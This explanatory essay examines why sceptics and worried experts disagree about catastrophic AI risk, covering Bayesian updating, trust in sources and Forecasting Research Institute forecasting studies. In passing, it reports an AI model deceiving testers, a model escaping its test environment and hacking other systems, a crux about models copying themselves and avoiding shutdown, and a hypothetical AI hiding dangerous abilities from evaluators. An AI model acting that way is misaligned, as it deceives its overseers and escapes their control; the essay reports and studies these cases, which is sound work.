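Two people can know the same arguments, reason without error and still end up far apart. *Bayes' rule* is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a doubter puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at 1% and a worried person puts it at 20%. In odds, these are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4. Both then see evidence that they agree is five times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. Their odds become 5 to 99 and 5 to 4, or about 5% and 56%. The gap has grown from 19 percentage points to 51, although they agreed on how strong the evidence was.

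If they then see more evidence of the same strength, and each piece is independent of the others, the gap keeps growing for a while before it closes:

| Pieces of evidence seen | Doubter | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| One | 5% | 56% | 51 |
| Two | 20% | 86% | 66 |
| Three | 56% | 97% | 41 |
| Four | 86% | 99% | 13 |

The doubter needs two pieces of evidence to reach the worried person's starting point. Whether the first piece widened the gap between them depends on the measure. The worried person's odds are about 25 times the doubter's both before and after it. The worried person's probability estimate is 20 times the doubter's before the first piece and about 12 times after it, so on that measure the two have moved closer.

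Reassuring evidence instead narrows the gap in percentage points. If both people see evidence that is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, they drop to about 0.2% and 5%, less than five points apart. Anyone who judges tools by that gap will therefore tend to favour those that reassure people, even if the danger is large.

In practice, people often disagree about the strength of the evidence too. Suppose an AI company announces that its testers have caught a model deceiving them. The worried person considers this five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, and moves to 56%. The doubter may think models would sometimes deceive testers either way, consider the announcement equally likely in both cases, and stay at 1%. A doubter who expects ordinary testing to catch such problems, as many of the doubters among Gates's interviewees did, could even take the announcement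 as a sign that testing works. If they consider it half as likely when a catastrophe is coming, their estimate falls to 0.5%, so the same news has moved two people in opposite directions without either making a mistake in reasoning.

This may explain why many experts don't respond to introductions to the arguments. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate on hearing it again, and the Harvard audience behaved roughly that way. Field suspects instead that people are defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. But the Field participant who rejected extrapolation from past trends was in effect treating those trends as almost no evidence either way. A clearer graph of the same trends wouldn't help, though evidence about how well such trends have held up might.

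This explanation can fit almost any result, because an analyst can nearly always choose starting odds and likelihood ratios afterwards that make people look rational. To test it properly, researchers would ask people for both numbers before showing them the evidence, then check whether their estimates moved as Bayes' rule requires. An information tool could collect the same numbers and show two people whether they disagree about how likely a catastrophe was to begin with or about what a particular incident shows. If they disagree about the starting odds, arguing about the incident won't settle their disagreement.

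### Loyalty to a group or trust in a source

The best-known challenge to the idea that ignorance causes doubt comes from research on climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and numeracy. People who scored higher on these tests worried very slightly less, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance explained a lack of concern, they should have worried more.

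Values mattered far more. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, gave an average rating of 7.4. "Hierarchical individualists", who favour established authority and dislike interference with individual choices, gave an average of 3.15. Higher test scores went with slightly more concern in the first group and slightly less in the second, so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored highest. The pattern was similar for nuclear power.

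Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding a belief. Colleagues may shun an oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, so both are better off agreeing with their friends. People who reason well are better at finding grounds for doing so. Psychologists call this *identity-protective reasoning*. Kahan and colleagues offered it as a provisional explanation that needed experiments to confirm it, because a survey can show that values and beliefs go together but not why.

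James Druckman and Mary McGrath replied in 2019 that people who sincerely want the truth would produce the same pattern if they trusted different sources. Suppose two people each put the chance of a danger at 10%, and then a scientist warns about it. One thinks the scientist would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. For this person, the warning is nine times as likely if the danger is real, so Bayes' rule raises their estimate to 50%. The other thinks the scientist would give the warning 90% of the time either way, so their estimate stays at 10%. People who follow science closely hear many such claims, so if different groups trust different scientists, their well-informed members could end up furthest apart even if no one is protecting an identity.

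The two explanations suggest different remedies. A source that people distrust can earn trust by being right in public, especially when the truth is inconvenient for its own side. But a good record may not help if people would lose friends by agreeing. The message then has to come from members of their own group, or stop implying that the group was wrong. Researchers can try to tell the explanations apart by paying people for accurate answers, which gives them a reason to put accuracy ahead of loyalty. This works for questions with known answers, but not for predictions about extinction by 2100, because nobody could pay out on them.

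It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI. Yampolskiy suggests that AI researchers resist the idea of catastrophic risk because their careers depend on AI, and that the prospect of a superior machine threatens people's sense of self-worth. But a safety researcher's career depends on the danger being real, so the argument about careers gives grounds for suspecting bias on both sides.

AI was also less tied to party loyalty than climate change, at least until recently. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of different kinds of scientist between 2023 and 2025. People thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, but their views of AI scientists were less politicised. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) likewise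 found that AI was not a polarised issue, though party supporters differed over whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The party splits in the polls of September 2026 suggest that this may be changing.

The companies' reputations are already becoming partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a Harris Poll, the reputations of all the AI companies except Anthropic had shifted to the right. Earlier that year, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let its technology be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. People who took a side in that dispute may now judge Anthropic's warnings partly on that basis.

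### When the warning comes from an AI company

Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who run AI companies, and critics have treated these warnings as marketing or as attempts at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that Elon Musk and other executives backed the 2023 call for a pause without pausing themselves. It suggests that they wanted to distract politicians negotiating the EU's AI Act from documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

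Rivals also dismiss warnings about AI as marketing. In April 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeated a warning about a "serious employment crisis" just after the company had unveiled a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Yet Altman and other company heads signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

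Suspicion of the companies' motives doesn't clearly favour either side. AlgorithmWatch points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents at its reactors. If companies normally minimise their dangers, a company's warning about its own product is surprising and ought to count for more. Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that conflicts of interest would lead AI companies to deny the danger, as tobacco and oil companies had done. The critics reply that fear helps sell AI, though it never helped sell cigarettes. Someone who accepts this should not treat a company's warning as evidence of danger.

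A sincere warning can also fail to persuade. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, says some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. Fortune (2026) argues that Amodei's warnings impressed engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who were probably inclined to trust Anthropic anyway. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but Amodei partly agrees that trust is the problem. In a reply that Willison (2026) quotes, he denies that warnings are the main cause of the public's negative view of AI and blames a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades.

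The most direct recent evidence on company leaders as messengers comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the first script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophic risks was that Musk, Altman and Amodei were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the messaging firm replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, acted deceptively, and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

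This fits with conservatives having discounted the speakers, but doesn't prove that they did. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. A concrete story may also be more persuasive than an appeal to authority, whoever the authorities are. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same account and vary only the speaker.

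Replacing the executives with a more trusted speaker would help with some people. When Bryson Gillette asked whose guidance on AI safety people trusted, university researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers did well. People who scored poorly on the quiz trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. But one in five adults trusted nobody, as did about one in four of the highest scorers. A tool for those people would have to let them check the evidence themselves.

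## What happened when sceptical and worried forecasters argued for months?

A five-minute article is a weak test of whether argument can change an expert's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two much longer tests. In 2022 it had superforecasters and experts argue for four months about threats to humanity, and in 2023 it paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks finding out why. The two sides still disagreed widely at the end of both projects. The projects measured persuasion rather than accuracy, since nobody yet knows which side is right. The 2023 project also produced an unusually detailed record of what each side would have to see before changing its mind.

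### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers took 169 superforecasters and experts through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share good arguments.

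*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader class of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher probabilities for the other extinction risks, but the groups disagreed most about AI. They often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, and both dates proved too late.

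Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because no result would embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much risk other participants saw.

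The extreme forecasts could have a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should make unremarkable forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, but it may happen only because worried people mostly talk to each other.

The lack of feedback is a problem whichever explanation is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters wait a long time for scores on questions like these, and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

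Some readers blamed the format instead. Scott Alexander objected that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough "for even a smart person to wrap their brain around the topic". One participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another, Damien Laird, saw discussion within teams dwindle. If these critics were right, people with more time, better-informed opponents and a single subject should have moved closer together.

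### Eight weeks on AI alone

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Eleven of the participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that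 funded the project, recommended or approved experts for the second group.

The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material on AI risk. Both groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

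At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

The debate explains little of even this small convergence. The concerned group's median is the sixth-highest of its 11 forecasts, and it fell because the person in that position went from 25% to 20%. That person said people had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and in May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement about extinction. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted. One who credited the discussions went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that an AI takes control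 without killing everyone straight away.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one changed nothing. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The way Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants made large changes less likely. Anyone whom the tournament had persuaded to go above 1% couldn't join the sceptics, so the study's sceptics had already held out for four months. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so it couldn't show how much of the concerned group's change came from events. With only 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed the medians.

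Participants in other adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Many of those scholars had run studies together and seen the results. The forecasters had no comparable results to look at, because the event they disagreed about is decades away.

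### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. One, Alexander's, was that people hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand the other side's case. At the end of the project they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported the arguments about rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals, and companies' incentives to be careless. A sceptic with the alias Blake even stated the complaint against sceptics forcefully, calling them "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines".

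This is a good reply to Alexander. The sceptics had read the literature, questioned experts and spent the equivalent of two working weeks on AI risk, and they still put the danger at around one in a thousand. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against Alexander's explanation moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because the researchers themselves judged whether the summaries matched, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

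The sceptics' summary of the concerned position also left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study noticed the omission. The sceptics had learned the individual arguments about AI but may have missed the assumption that led from those arguments to a high probability of catastrophe.

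The reading was also one-sided. The sceptics studied the case for AI risk and questioned its advocates, but the worried forecasters had no equivalent programme on the case against it. The study is evidence that exposure to the arguments for AI risk doesn't persuade sceptics. It is weaker evidence that exposure to sceptics doesn't reassure worried forecasters.

### Which discoveries would change a forecaster's mind?

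Another possible explanation is that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should disagree less once they learn what AI can do by 2030. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, which some software now tries to do too. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of another four.

To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called the *value of information* (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change one person's belief. Let U be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be the event that the answer to the crux question is yes. P(U | C) is the forecast a person would give for U after learning that C had happened. A consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy:

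P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and the researchers calculated P(U | not C) from those three. Suppose a concerned forecaster starts with a P(U) of 25%, gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true, and would drop to 6.2% if it did. Their forecast if the crux doesn't come true must then be (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%.

The equation also means that people contradict themselves if they expect new evidence to raise their forecast on average. During the project, one sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised that their current forecast must be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

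VOI therefore measures the expected size of the change and ignores its direction:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

KL stands for *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, KL(p, q) is the score a forecaster should expect to lose by staying at the old forecast q when the evidence supports p. The researchers used logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

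With logarithms to base 10, the concerned forecaster's drop from 25% to 6.2% has a KL of 0.054, and the rise to 29.7% has a KL of 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives a VOI of about 0.013. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe happens would have the highest possible VOI, which is 0.244 for someone at 25%. The crux's VOI is about 5% of that maximum.

This invented example is close to what Rosenberg and colleagues found. The median value of each participant's most informative question was 5.3% of the value of a perfect answer for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics. For a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, a crux with a 20% chance of coming true would be worth about 9.5% if it moved them to 3.4% when it came true and to 0.4% when it didn't. These figures may be too high, because picking each person's best result from more than 30 hurried forecasts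 will tend to select some errors that inflate the value.

Many popular questions had no value of information (VOI) for the median member of either group, meaning that the person's forecast would be the same whatever the answer. They included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, whether the law would require AI systems to be tested before release, and whether the political parties would split widely over AI's importance. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data, a sceptic with a forecast of 3% gave a 15% chance to a wave of deadly and expensive AI-assisted cyberattacks, but would have stayed at 3% if the attacks happened.

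Some of the zeros may reflect poor wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, yet four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it wouldn't have changed the median member's forecast in either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who was judging.

Sceptics with very low forecasts also can't consistently expect those forecasts to rise much. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later going above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic who says that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would make much difference isn't necessarily being stubborn, since such a low forecast requires a view close to that.

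### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them just as far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the *value of discrimination* (VOD), which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. If a and b are their forecasts, the formulas are:

disagreement = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = disagreement now − [p × disagreement if C + (1 − p) × disagreement if not C]

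The disagreement equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. The pair should expect to end up closer if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. Because the pair will usually disagree about how likely the crux is, the researchers calculated a compromise value for p by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root.

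The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. This question would narrow the gap most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question would do so for more than seven pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs by the share of disagreement the answer would remove, and used the middle pair, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, as their example.

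| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake's odds on the finding are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, or a probability of about 22%. The disagreement measure is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a positive finding or 0.401 without one. The average of those two outcomes, weighted by 22% and 78%, is 0.466, about 5.35% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the original 22.7-point gap by this percentage to get an expected gap of 21.48 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. By either method, the best shared question they found would narrow the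 gap by roughly one point.

If evaluators found evidence of dangerous abilities, both forecasts would rise, but Yael's would rise much more, so the gap would widen. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends on using a compromise between the pair's estimates of p, the probability that evaluators find such evidence. At Yael's own estimate of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so Yael has no reason to expect it to narrow. At Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9.

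The concerned forecasters disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Five of them would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points. One participant, Ume, would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so one that displayed them was probably safe. A tool that collected only each camp's median view would miss such large disagreements within the camp.

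### Why the two sides wanted different evidence

The next table shows how informative each group found six of the leading questions, all of which are due to be settled by 2030. Each figure is the group's median VOI as a share of the VOI of a perfect answer.

| What would happen by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
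| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters see at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 0.01% | 1.51% |

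The concerned forecasters mostly wanted to know whether anyone was solving the *alignment problem*, which is how to prevent misalignment. Both groups gave a 5% chance that it would be solved in principle. Such a solution would have cut the median concerned forecast to 2% but left the median sceptic's unchanged. This makes sense if the sceptics never thought misalignment would lead to extinction. They doubted that an AI could kill everyone and that it would seek power, so they wanted evidence of deadlier technology or of an AI misbehaving.

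For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer the explanation that if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. They don't think participants meant to follow the crowd. A sceptic called Gus said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and wanted to know why they had changed their minds before he changed his. This resembles the account of climate opinion in which people who sincerely want the truth keep disagreeing because they trust different sources. Rosenberg and colleagues can't rule out social pressure, though, and they leave it to future work to distinguish the two explanations.

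The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to push the groups apart. In the median pair for this question, Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried or raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, the sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33. An information tool that reported only what alignment researchers think could therefore widen disagreement even if its reports were accurate.

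The shared crux looks more promising when we separate how likely people thought it was from how they would react to it. The median sceptic gave the finding of dangerous abilities only a 1% chance, against 25% for the median concerned participant, but would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux, the median value of this one rose about 120-fold, making it the second most informative. Many sceptics expected to learn little from the question because they thought the event was unlikely, not because they would have ignored it.

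However, people's forecasts of their own future reactions may be unreliable. After ten minutes' thought about a question on two increasingly destructive AI disasters, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median participant in that group expected to lower it to 17%. Several concerned participants expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some of the group later lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy. The rankings of questions are also uncertain. When the researchers redrew their small sample many times, the sceptics' top question ranked above each rival in about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of most of their other questions was largely noise.

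The researchers also did not ask how people would react if several of these events happened together. Ten surprises might change a sceptic's view much more than any one of them would, particularly if they all pointed the same way.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

A third possible explanation is that the groups expected different things after 2030, although both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability given for this was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

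At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale (the median country had recently scored 5.7). The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

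| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because each figure is a separate median. Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never. Sceptics expected that a few important tasks would still need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

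The groups nearly agreed partly because the question was broader. The 30% and the 40% include worlds where people survive in misery, which isn't an existential catastrophe. On AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were still 12% and 0.02%. The groups also gave 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the gap doesn't depend on whether a few people would survive. A forecast for the year 3000 is also little more than a guess. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

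The result still matters for policy, because someone who expects the danger in 2300 may think there is plenty of time to prepare. But several sceptics found even their own forecasts for this century alarming. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". On that view, people could agree on many policies without agreeing on whose forecast is right.

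### Different ideas of what normally happens

The last explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried forecasters started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans reached them.

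A concerned participant called Teshi described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics think a long chain of things must go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group thinks several things must go right for it to survive. If five things must go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is only 59%. The groups disagree about what will happen if nobody does anything special, and evidence about any single step may not change their views on that.

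The groups also differed on how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference in worldview, but commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what it showed. One pointed out that the concerned may trust such arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples to draw on. The first commenter answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough.

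That answer has some force, but it assumes that accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on unprecedented ones. It also counts only the AI safety researchers' failure to persuade, though the sceptics' arguments did little to change those researchers' minds either. Rosenberg and colleagues propose checking whether the two groups reason in the same way about other subjects, and whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make worse forecasts. The tournament's results so far don't clearly favour either camp. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

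## Have events since 2022 moved the sceptics?

The sceptics who took part in the 2023 project found the case for AI risk too theoretical, and wanted evidence of deadlier technology or of an AI misbehaving. Since then, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. Many sceptics now expect AI to bring bigger changes to the world than they previously expected. There is much less evidence that they now think AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

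### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Thirty-eight of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results, four of which concern what AI could do. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

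| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Each of these results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is much lower than the figure of about 65 that four independent results would give. The results weren't independent, since whatever made models better at MATH probably also helped them at the Olympiad.

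More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. Models reached 94% by September 2026.

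The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the experts made their forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. These successes are among several results that came sooner than the median expert expected. They don't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, because anyone who gave that forecast must have allowed some chance of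 success in 2026.

Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter replied that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

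In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has a stake in the conclusion. But he also reports that his own forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was far off.

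Some worried forecasters have done well on questions like these. Epoch AI examined one group's forecasts for 2025. Half the group expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This group forecast only about a year ahead, while the tournament's forecasters looked up to three years ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that worried people are better forecasters.

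### Why track records haven't settled the dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. People who can't judge the arguments themselves would therefore have ended up with much the same view of the long-run risk whether they trusted the most accurate forecasters or the least accurate.

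One reason may be that the test did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The most and least accurate groups of participants, such as superforecasters and domain experts, were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple prediction of no change, because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. A forecaster who expected little change would have done well on those questions and badly on the ones about AI.

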